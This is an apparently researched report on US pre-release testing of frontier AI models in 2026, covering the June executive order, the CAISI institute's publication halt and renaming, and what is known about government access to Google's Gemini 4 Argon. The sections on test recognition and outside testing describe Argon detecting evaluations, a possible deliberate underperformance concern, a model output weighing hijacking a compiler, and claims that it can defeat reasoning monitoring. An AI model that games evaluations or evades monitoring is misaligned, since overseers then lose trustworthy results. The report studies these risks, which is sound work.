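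Companies outside the meetings could not tell how the government would treat their models. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. Allied governments also did not know whether they might count as trusted partners, which matters to Britain because UK AISI has its own arrangement to test Google's models.

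The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it again on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what was still unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether companies can still share them with foreign governments.

The framework still seems to have been unpublished in mid-November. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, discussed voluntary pre-release testing under the June order at a White House meeting that month, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic-language account of a Bloomberg report. The account does not indicate that officials had released the framework. Lutnick's presence at least shows that the Commerce Department was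 still involved.

### Which companies have joined

The White House has not published a list of participants, so the names come from press reports, which describe different degrees of involvement. The White House announced no agreements after the August meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Company | Commented on the draft (Axios) | Met officials about the framework (Campus Technology) | Listed as taking part (AI Now Institute) |
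|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Not named | Not named | Yes |

The last column relies on a press article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry. The article lists the six companies as examples, so there may be others. The White House told Axios that it was talking to "many more" companies than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

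Meta and Nvidia appear here, but as of May they were not among the five developers with announced CAISI agreements. xAI had an agreement but appears in none of the three columns.

Google was one of three developers that gave the government feedback before the deadline, and it planned to attend the August meeting, according to the news-agency story *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). Those reports show that Google helped to shape the framework and probably saw the final text, but they do not show that it joined or agreed to hand over a model.

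The most direct evidence of Google's participation in the framework came in late September with Gemini 4 Argon. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that Google was participating in "a U.S. government voluntary process for pre-release access" to powerful models. That description fits the June order well, but it would also fit Google's agreement with CAISI. Google's participation in the framework is therefore a reasonable inference, but it is unconfirmed.

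Google's parent company, Alphabet, also signed a non-binding accord with Trump that autumn. Shorouk News describes the accord as supporting independent auditors and safeguards. It is separate from the June order, so Alphabet's signature does not show that Google joined the framework.

### Is it a licence in practice?

Critics from different political camps argue that the process is voluntary only on paper. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from a left-leaning think tank, bases this claim largely on two events in June:

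- **Anthropic:** on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict the supply of a technology to foreigners, to the company's Mythos and Fable models. The public lost access to them.
- **OpenAI:** on 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said it had done so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch.

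*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached the same conclusion in June and added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

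The best reply is that these events are weak evidence about the order itself. Both took place before the framework was finished, and the government acted against Anthropic under a separate power, which it could have used even if Trump had never signed the order. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* nevertheless treats the new system as the way the government shaped the release of both models.

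The reply is right on the narrow legal question, since the order contains no licence requirement. But a company deciding whether to cooperate will care more about what happens if it refuses than about which law officials might use. OpenAI agreed to a request, and its launch stayed limited for about twelve days. It agreed two weeks after Anthropic's models had gone offline, which probably influenced its decision.

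Google has the same reason to be careful, although neither case involved a Gemini model. The institute cannot block a Gemini release, but its parent department has already forced another company's models off the market. Google might reasonably ask whether test results it shares with the institute could reach officials considering export controls.

### The risk of political use

An unpublished process also makes it harder to tell whether officials treat companies fairly. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which the government accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but rejects the Democratic National Committee. It also suggests that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own.

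Before Trump signed the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that any vetting of models before release would give the government great leverage over companies, because it could hold up their revenue. It said officials might first ask for reasonable safety measures and later use the same leverage to restrict speech. This argument is strongest against a compulsory system, and applies to the June order only to the extent that companies feel unable to refuse.

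Just Security is more concerned about cooperation between the government and the largest companies. The order calls for officials to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other outside group, so the leading companies could help write rules that keep competitors out. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to engage with agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners, which Just Security takes as a sign of a patronage system.

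On this view, Google is more likely to gain from the process than lose. Google saw a draft and commented on it, while smaller developers had to guess what it contained.

There is no public evidence that officials have used the framework to favour or punish a company. The Center for American Progress accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too. It is suspicious mainly because of the administration's wider record, including the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the framework's secrecy. Publishing the rules for choosing trusted partners would answer much of this criticism without revealing anything about the classified benchmark.

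A technical agency's involvement would normally offer some protection, but critics also doubt the institute's independence. A White House office recently asked the institute's staff to report to it informally, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story published by América TeVé.

### Early warning without a veto

The main argument for the order is that the government can prepare for a dangerous model without deciding whether the public may use it. A model that finds unknown software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. If officials know a month ahead what a model can find, they can warn the owners of vulnerable systems and help them install fixes.

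Other parts of the order support this aim. Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. He also told CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Anthropic had already done something similar on its own with Mythos.

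NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* treats the order's clause against compulsory licensing as the most important, but it praises the benchmark, which could measure when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The Center considers the benchmark a sturdier basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. It also thinks a future government could build a compulsory system on the benchmark, as some of the order's opponents fear.

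Early warning depends on developers asking for an assessment. The thirty-day period may also be too short. It could be enough to patch a few widely used programs, but hospitals and local utilities often take much longer to update their systems, and the developer can go ahead with its release when the period ends.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that voluntary testing is not enough, and that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would require developers to give the NSA pre-release access to covered models for 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. The reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well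 as hacking.

Under the bill, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, although it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The Commerce Department would write the regulations. If Congress passed the bill, Google could no longer choose whether to submit a covered Gemini model for government testing.

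## Gemini models since the agreement, and government access to Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 4 Argon was the first top-tier Gemini model that Google released after Google DeepMind signed its agreement with the institute in May 2026. On 30 September, Google gave the model to selected cybersecurity teams and said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary early-access process. It opened Argon to paying customers worldwide on 13 October.

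Google's announcement is stronger evidence of US government access than anything the company is known to have said about an earlier Gemini model. It does less to show that the government tested the model, because Google did not say in it which agency was involved, whether officials already had the model or what they planned to do with it.

### Smaller models and a cancelled one

Between the agreement and Argon, Google mainly released Flash models, its faster and cheaper line. It released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July. *Gemini 3.6 Flash Is Here* (Sankrityayan, 2026) describes the model as doing roughly the same thinking as its predecessor at lower cost. In early September, Google introduced Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a security version of a later model.

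It is unconfirmed whether Google's model cards for these releases name CAISI, or any other American body, as a tester. CAISI is small and its 2024 agreements gave it access to "major new models", so a modest update such as 3.6 Flash would probably have been a low priority.

Flash Cyber is a more likely candidate for government testing. Google offers it for finding and fixing software flaws, and released it a month after officials finished the framework for the June executive order on hacking ability. Google could have asked the NSA to assess it, but there is no public sign that it did.

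Google had also planned to release a larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, that summer. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, originally said the model would come out in June, but in September the company said it no longer planned to release it, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*. The agreement allows the institute to test models before release, so its staff could have examined 3.5 Pro without the public knowing, but no evidence has emerged that they did.

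### Who got Argon, and when

Google released Argon in stages, and people outside the company were already using it when Google described its dealings with the government.

| Who | When | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Google staff | Before 30 September | Internal use, including a version without cyber guardrails |
| Selected members of the Fairwind Program | From 30 September | A version without cyber guardrails, for defensive work |
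| US government | No date given in the announcement | Not stated |
| Early customers, including Deloitte and LexisNexis | Before the wide release | Not stated |
| Paying developers, businesses and subscribers | 13 October | The commercial version |

Fairwind is Google's scheme for giving security teams early use of models that could also help attackers. Riley (2026) reports in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that the scheme opened on 3 September with Flash Cyber and by the end of the month had more than 650 member organisations, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. On 13 October Google said it would admit hundreds more.

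Applicants must pass background checks on their security history and ethical record. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* also requires members to limit access to their own cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams, to track how employees use the model, and not to share or resell it. They may use it to simulate authorised attacks, take software apart or analyse malware, but only for defence and academic research.

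Google DeepMind lists governments among the defenders it wants to help, and Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* describes Fairwind's members as governments and trusted partners. A US agency could therefore have received Argon through Fairwind, separately from any testing agreement.

Such an agency would be a user of the model rather than an evaluator. Its security team could use the model to look for flaws in the agency's own systems, but the terms are poorly suited to measuring how much harm the model could do. Google also said it had removed only the cyber guardrails, so the model would presumably still refuse a Fairwind member's questions about biological weapons. An evaluator measuring that risk would want a version without those refusals.

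### What Google said about the government

Google wrote on 30 September that it was "actively engaged in the U.S. government's voluntary process" for giving officials "pre-release" access to models (quoted in The Indian Express, *What is Gemini 4 Argon*). It said it would keep collecting feedback from early testers and adjusting its guardrails before offering Argon to developers, businesses and consumers "as soon as possible".

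The sentence does not mention CAISI, the NSA or the June order, so it is unclear which process Google meant. "Engaged in" is also vague, because it could describe a company that was still discussing terms, waiting for the NSA's decision or answering officials' questions about a model they had already tested.

Digital Trends wrote that Google would release Argon widely only after it finished testing with US government agencies and a small group of trusted partners. Google's own statement is weaker. Google promised to gather feedback and improve its guardrails before the wide release, and said the government process would go on "while we gradually expand access". It did not promise to wait for officials to finish, or say that they were testing anything.

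The wide release on 13 October is therefore not evidence that officials had completed a test or approved the model. Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reproduces Pichai's message on X that day, which lists the products in which people could use Argon and does not mention the government.

Google's own explanation for the delay was that a release at this level of capability required a phased approach, and that it needed to strengthen its safeguards in four areas: misuse, prompt injection, monitoring for misalignment, and the closed environments in which the model runs. Hindustan Times lists these areas in *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. Google could work on all four without the government.

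OpenAI said the government asked for a similar delay to GPT-5.6 that summer, but Google has not attributed Argon's thirteen-day delay to an official request. The Indian Express suggested that Google wanted to avoid a standoff like Anthropic's, which would be a reason to cooperate before being asked. Google also had a reason to hurry because it had cancelled its previous flagship, and CNA described the release as an attempt to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays.

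### Argon and the 30-day window

Under the June order, the government can have a designated model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners". Argon's release dates do not fully match this schedule.

If the Fairwind members who received Argon on 30 September were trusted partners in the order's sense, government access could have begun on 31 August at the earliest, and the early-access period would have ended on 30 September. But Google said that day that it was still engaged in the process.

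One explanation is that officials received Argon in September and kept it. The order limits how early the government can get a model, but not how long it can keep using it. Google would have had a working model to share, since thousands of its employees were already using Argon by the announcement, including on large engineering projects.

Alternatively, Google and the government may have counted back from the wide release, in which case access could have started as early as 13 September. Google's wording gives this reading some support. It spoke of "pre-release" access on the day that outside security teams got the model, so it evidently did not regard the Fairwind stage as the release.

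A third possibility is that officials got access only around the time of the announcement. They would then have had about thirteen days before the public could pay to use Argon, less than half the maximum. That is also slightly less than the longest continuous access that any outside tester had to another developer's model before release, which was between two and three weeks according to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 assessment.

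Under this third reading, the government would have lost most of the head start the order was meant to give it, because private security teams would have had the model just as early. The loss might matter little for patching software, since many of those teams protect the organizations that officials would have wanted to warn. It would matter more for testing whether the model was dangerous, which Google did not ask Fairwind members to do.

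All three readings depend on the NSA having designated Argon as a covered frontier model. Google did not say this in its announcement, and neither has the government. If the government instead got access under Google's agreement with the institute, the 30 days do not apply, and the public terms of that agreement set no minimum or maximum period.

### What Google could not rule out

Google's own findings show what a government tester would have wanted to check. In the summary of its safety report, quoted by thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Google said it had seen "a significant step up in capability" over earlier Gemini models in its severe-risk areas. It could not rule out that Argon, without its protections, was approaching three thresholds:

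- Cyber Uplift Level 1, at which a model could significantly help people who carry out high-impact cyberattacks.
- The first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, in the case of biological information that could contribute to severe harm.
- A level for stealth and situational awareness, at which a model might undermine or evade human oversight.

The first two are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Google classes the third as a Tracked Capability Level, another kind of threshold it now uses alongside CCLs.

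Google said it could not rule out that Argon was getting close to the thresholds, and that it had put protections in place in response. It did not say that the model had reached any threshold. The cybersecurity finding is a change from 2025, when Google judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of the critical level. The CBRN doubt is not new, since Google could not at first rule out that level for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think either.

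Mowshowitz thought Argon was much stronger than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but he did not find the results alarming and saw none of the biggest warning signs. He also compared Google's account with what OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own models.

The cyber finding leaves government testers with the question of how much Argon could help an attacker who already has some skill. Google's public figures are not enough to answer it, because most of them measure defence. On CWE-bench, a test of repairing security flaws, Argon scored 68%, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7. Google also said that Argon found a critical flaw in hospital software that earlier frontier models had missed. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) points out that Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw. The figures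 for finding flaws came from internal tests.

By "voluntary process", Google may have meant the process in the June order, which covers only hacking. If Google shared Argon through that process alone, the government may not have checked the biological finding, which is one of the two most serious findings about the model.

Testers would need a version with reduced safeguards to check either, since Google's statement is about the "unmitigated" model. Google evidently had a version without cyber guardrails, because it gave one to Fairwind members. It is not public whether Google gave officials that version, or one with its biological protections removed as well.

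### Outside testers in the safety report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217 pages long, compared with six for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. Google said it had expanded its reporting because capabilities were advancing quickly and managing the risks required more transparency.

Google dated the report October 2026, so the first Fairwind members probably had Argon before they could read it. Google also published a post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on the day of the wide release. Even so, it was much quicker than with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose first, brief model card came about three weeks after the public release.

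The contents list has a general section called "Independent External Safety Testing", sections with the same title under CBRN risks, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and a separate section called "Working with Other Third Parties". None of the five can fill more than two pages, because in each case the next heading comes one page later.

The contents list and the passages Mowshowitz quotes don't show who the testers were, how long they had the model, which version they used or what they found. Google may give some or all of these details in the sections themselves, and could name an American government body in any of them. The report therefore can't yet count as evidence that Google included the institute or left it out.

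The layout of the Argon report shows one likely gap. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro summarised outside evaluators' findings on automated research and misalignment as well as on the other risks. The Argon report assesses automated AI research and losing control of a model at length, but neither assessment has a heading for external testing. Outsiders may still have examined these risks, and Google may cover their work in the general section. If no outsiders did, readers have only Google's word for some of its most reassuring conclusions, such as its finding that Argon had not significantly sped up AI research from end to end. The institute may not fill the gap, because automated research is not among the risks it concentrates on.

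Google said in September that internal and external red teams had tested its safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse. It did not name the external teams in that statement. Google described their task as getting past the safeguards, which is different from measuring what the model could do without them.

Google still chooses its testers, as it did under its earlier promises. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving external parties "where required or appropriate".

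Mowshowitz's complaints about the report are a good argument for outside testing. He often could not tell what the scores meant, and said that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that the new model always came out ahead. An independent tester that chose its own tasks and comparison models could correct for this if it also published the results.

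### When the model may recognise a test

Mowshowitz reports that Argon recognised when it was being evaluated much more often than earlier Gemini models did. He thought it unclear how much this affected the results, and saw evidence in both directions. Better access would not solve this problem, which Google evidently considers relevant to biological testing, since the CBRN part of its report has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance".

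In one output, Argon wrote that if it hijacked a compiler, the program that turns source code into working software, it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". It concluded that it must not hijack it. The reason it gave for behaving well might not apply outside a laboratory.

Reading the model's reasoning helps testers see when it refers to a test. Mowshowitz says that Argon's reasoning is readable by default. He adds that the model can often defeat this kind of monitoring when it has a motive to, though doing so somewhat worsens its performance on hard tasks. Outsiders would need access to the reasoning to monitor it this way, and the announcement does not say whether government testers had it.

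### Testing without sharing the questions

On 27 August, about a month before Google announced Argon, Google DeepMind (2026) described "double-blind" evaluations of Gemini, a recently developed method that could make government testing easier. Until then, an outside test had usually required either the evaluators to show the developer their questions before the test or the developer to hand over the model's weights, its most valuable trade secret.

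In a double-blind test, the model answers the evaluator's questions inside a protected part of Google's cloud service. The evaluator never sees the model's weights and Google never sees the questions, and each side can verify through cryptographic checks that its own material has stayed private. Google DeepMind said this was especially important for sensitive evaluations, such as those on cybersecurity or by government bodies.

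The method addresses an obstacle for the NSA and the institute. If Google's engineers learned what was in the government's classified hacking benchmark, they could train a model to do well on it, even unintentionally, and later scores would be less reliable. No public evidence shows that any American agency has used the method on Argon or any other model.

Classified questions would probably still need a system cleared for secrets, however good the encryption. Keeping questions secret also does not give a tester more time, a version of the model with fewer safeguards, or the right to publish.

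### Britain publishes results, but on OpenAI's models

The institute has not published an evaluation of Argon, but that is little indication of whether it carried one out. Miller (2026), in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI in June to stop releasing public reports on its evaluations of advanced models. This is consistent with the Associated Press's report in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

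Britain's institute, UK AISI, was still publishing, and on 1 December it released results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built with the American security firm SpecterOps. The models started with access to the network but no login details, and had to take control of the Windows systems in the research department. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The article does not mention any Gemini model.

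UK AISI may still have had access to Argon. Google has a written agreement to share models with the institute, and the institute may have left Argon out of this test or the published results.

The British test would help to settle Google's doubts about the cyber threshold because it measured a whole attack on a defended network, with the models' safeguards switched off. It also suggests that thirteen days would be long enough for useful work if a test environment already existed. The median successful run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, so testers could repeat the test several times in that time. Building the network and interpreting the attacks would take much longer.

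Even a result like this would leave part of the question open. UK AISI warned that no human defenders were watching the network, that it had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and that a configuration mistake had given the models a better starting position than it intended. It also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is what Google's threshold is about. To test Argon against that threshold, officials would have to compare how far people get with and without the model.

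## June to November 2026: CAISI stops publishing and is renamed

About five weeks after Google DeepMind signed its agreement with CAISI, the press reported that White House officials had told the institute to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Its director resigned in July, and an acting head has run it since. In the autumn it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and in November the Associated Press reported that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Nothing public suggests that Google's agreement has ended, but the public is now much less likely to see the results of any tests on Gemini.

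### The halt in publication

On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had instructed CAISI to stop issuing public assessments while the government carried out the executive order of 2 June. CAISI was still evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. The article is also available from Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

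The Journal's sources described a dispute over who should test AI models. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security more weight. The order was a win for them because it put the NSA in charge of designating models. Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said that the whole administration was "working closely together".

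She did not explain the halt. The order required a classified benchmark, so officials may have wanted to decide what was secret before CAISI published more about how well models can hack.

The Commerce Department deleted its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, and Rozen could not get a reason from the department at the time. According to the Journal's sources, White House officials told CAISI to remove the announcement while they completed the executive order. It doesn't seem to have returned after Trump signed the order. NIST's list of the institute's news in early June doesn't include it, and neither does its list of AI news in mid-November.

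### Reports on Chinese models continue

Despite the halt, the institute published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (NIST, 2026) on 17 July, which covers a Chinese model that anyone can download. Its testers judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison.

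Six days later, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the British institute on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, models had to turn known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 did not run its own code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

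The accompanying text does not name those American models or show whether Gemini was among them. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which probably required help from the developers. Google's agreement could have provided that kind of access, but so could OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

The institute has not explained why it could still report on Chinese models. The AI Action Plan had asked for such reports, and they serve the administration's aim of showing that American AI is ahead. In early August, the White House declared the testing framework complete, which finished the main task the halt was supposed to cover. The reports did not resume, and by mid-November NIST's news list showed no model evaluation after Kimi K3.

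The institute had published little about American models even before the halt. Its last full public report on a single American model was the December 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1, eighteen months earlier.

### Requests from Congress and a lawsuit

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June, although the Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the missing reports to August. In the letter, which his office published as *CAISI Letter* (2026), Budd supported a role for the NSA and asked that CAISI be able to work alongside it and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

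Five Democratic senators sent a letter on 3 August, mainly to ask how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models. They cited the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They also wanted Congress to give the evaluation of frontier models a basis in law.

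The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Three heads in four months

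The institute's leadership was unstable even before Google signed. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns after four days as director because of his ties to Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon because it had refused to loosen its limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over later that month. He announced the agreement with Google on 5 May, and the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

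Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports a department official's claim that everyone had always understood Fall's appointment to be temporary. If so, his exit was less surprising, but the institute had not had a long-term leader since Burns. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. He had reportedly spent several weeks assessing candidates for the permanent job, but it was still vacant in November. The Associated Press reported that the institute has also lost other staff.

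Raman runs all of NIST, so the institute now has a part-time head. A change of director would not end Google's agreement, but a permanent director would be better placed to argue for publishing results or for a larger role under the June order.

The White House had meanwhile given AI work to other bodies. In July it launched Gold Eagle to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. NDTV noted that the Commerce Department was among the participants but that CAISI was not named. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its leaders, none of them from the Commerce Department, are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence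 Force*.

### The new name

Trump signed the order that led to the new name on 29 September 2026. He justified the change by claiming that today's systems "represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence", as quoted in RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The new name can mislead because AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, while the institute tests ordinary commercial models such as Gemini.

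The order tells agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and in documents that are not laws, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST's web page on AI, in use since 2017, was titled *Super intelligence* by the next day.

The change from CAISI to CAISSI seems to result from this rule, although the rule explains only the words "Super Intelligence" and not "Advancing". Unlike Lutnick's renaming in 2025, this one came with no new duties. NIST's web page still lists voluntary agreements, unclassified evaluations and studies of foreign systems, with "SI" in place of "AI".

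### What the institute still publishes

In October the institute published ten voluntary practices, written with the NSA and CISA, for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. The practices deal with AI agents that act without instruction and undermine the rules or safeguards meant to contain them. ExecutiveGov describes five phases, from preparing for an incident to reporting it. Under the practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behaviour, confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work, and notify the government.

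The institute drew on existing guidance for cybersecurity incidents and on its experience running secure tests of frontier models. Members of the NIST consortium, to which Google belongs, gave feedback through a group that works on AI agents. The institute has stopped publishing evaluations of models but still issues general guidance, so the Associated Press's statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad.

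The guidance also shows that the institute and the NSA can work together, as Budd had asked. But it contains advice to developers and does not describe how any particular model behaved. If a Gemini agent broke out of a test environment and Google followed the guidance, the government would hear about it, but the public might not.

### Who the institute answers to

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials with knowledge of continuing conversations, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. The news agency did not name the office or say who made the request. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute.

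According to the story's headline, staff are already "reporting to the White House", but the text establishes only that someone asked them to. An informal arrangement would leave the institute officially inside NIST, so there may be no document that could confirm or disprove the account. The account is consistent with the Journal's report in June that White House officials were telling CAISI what it could publish.

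Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts to make policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, objects to treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, which he thinks pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The leadership of the Super Intelligence Force partly supports his view. It includes intelligence and Pentagon officials, but also the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

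The Associated Press reported that others expect the institute to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to Trump, but did not name any of them. Their view is plausible, because CAISI's trouble in 2026 was partly that it had too little influence. Officials left it out of Gold Eagle and, according to the Journal, out of the section on AI threats in a national security memorandum. Its budget is also small. In June, OpenAI asked for the institute to have more resources and responsibilities, though OpenAI has a testing agreement with it and so has its own interest in keeping a tester it knows.

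No one has publicly reported officials changing a finding. The two reports from July are fairly balanced. CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found that it might resist some attacks better than other Chinese models, which would be surprising if officials had edited the report to belittle Chinese AI. There is much stronger evidence that officials have muted the institute, because they told it to stop publishing and no report on an American model has appeared since. The critics' worry about altered findings is speculative for now, but nobody can check it while the findings stay secret.

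Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that even a budget as large as the British institute's might not give CAISI the authority it needs, because its responsibilities are not in law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for Congress to make CAISI a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. That law would make it harder for an administration to sideline the institute, but the White House could still influence what CAISI publishes unless the law also required it to release its results. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that Congress had passed such a law, that CAISI had a permanent director or that it had resumed publishing reports.

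### What outsiders can learn about Gemini

Google signed its agreement on 5 May, and the halt in publishing was publicly known by 9 June. For about five weeks, the institute could have tested a Gemini model under the agreement and freely published the results, but Google released no top-tier model in that time. Gemini 4 Argon came out in October, when there was little prospect of a public report.

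OpenAI left the results of the government's o1 evaluation out of its own safety document, but the public could still read them because NIST published them. If Google mentioned a government test of Argon without giving the results, readers would have no other document to consult.

Google's silence would be even harder to interpret. It could mean that the institute never tested the model, that it tested the model and found nothing important, or that it found a serious problem that Google then fixed or decided to accept. While the institute was publishing reports, outsiders had some chance of telling which was true.

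Officials told CAISI to stop publishing, but there is no public sign that they gave developers the same instruction. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of the institute's tests in September 2025. Google could remove much of the doubt by publishing a similar account for Argon that names the agency, the dates of access, the version tested and the main findings, though readers would still depend on Google's choice of what to include.

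Other sources could only partly replace CAISI's publications. UK AISI still publishes evaluations and has its own agreement with Google. The White House accord that Google signed in September calls for an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check the company's controls. In the text reproduced by RedState, however, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four listed commitments requires publication. The Associated Press reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies keep their promises.

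Secrecy may also help the government. Google might be more willing to hand over an unreleased model, or one without safeguards, if it knows that embarrassing results will stay private. Officials could then learn more about Gemini than they would if the reports were public. But Google would also face less pressure to act on what they found.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called in July for an independent, industry-led body to oversee AI, NDTV reported. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Such a body might be better protected from the White House than the institute is, but it would be closer to the companies. Outsiders would need to know who paid for it and whether it had to publish its findings.
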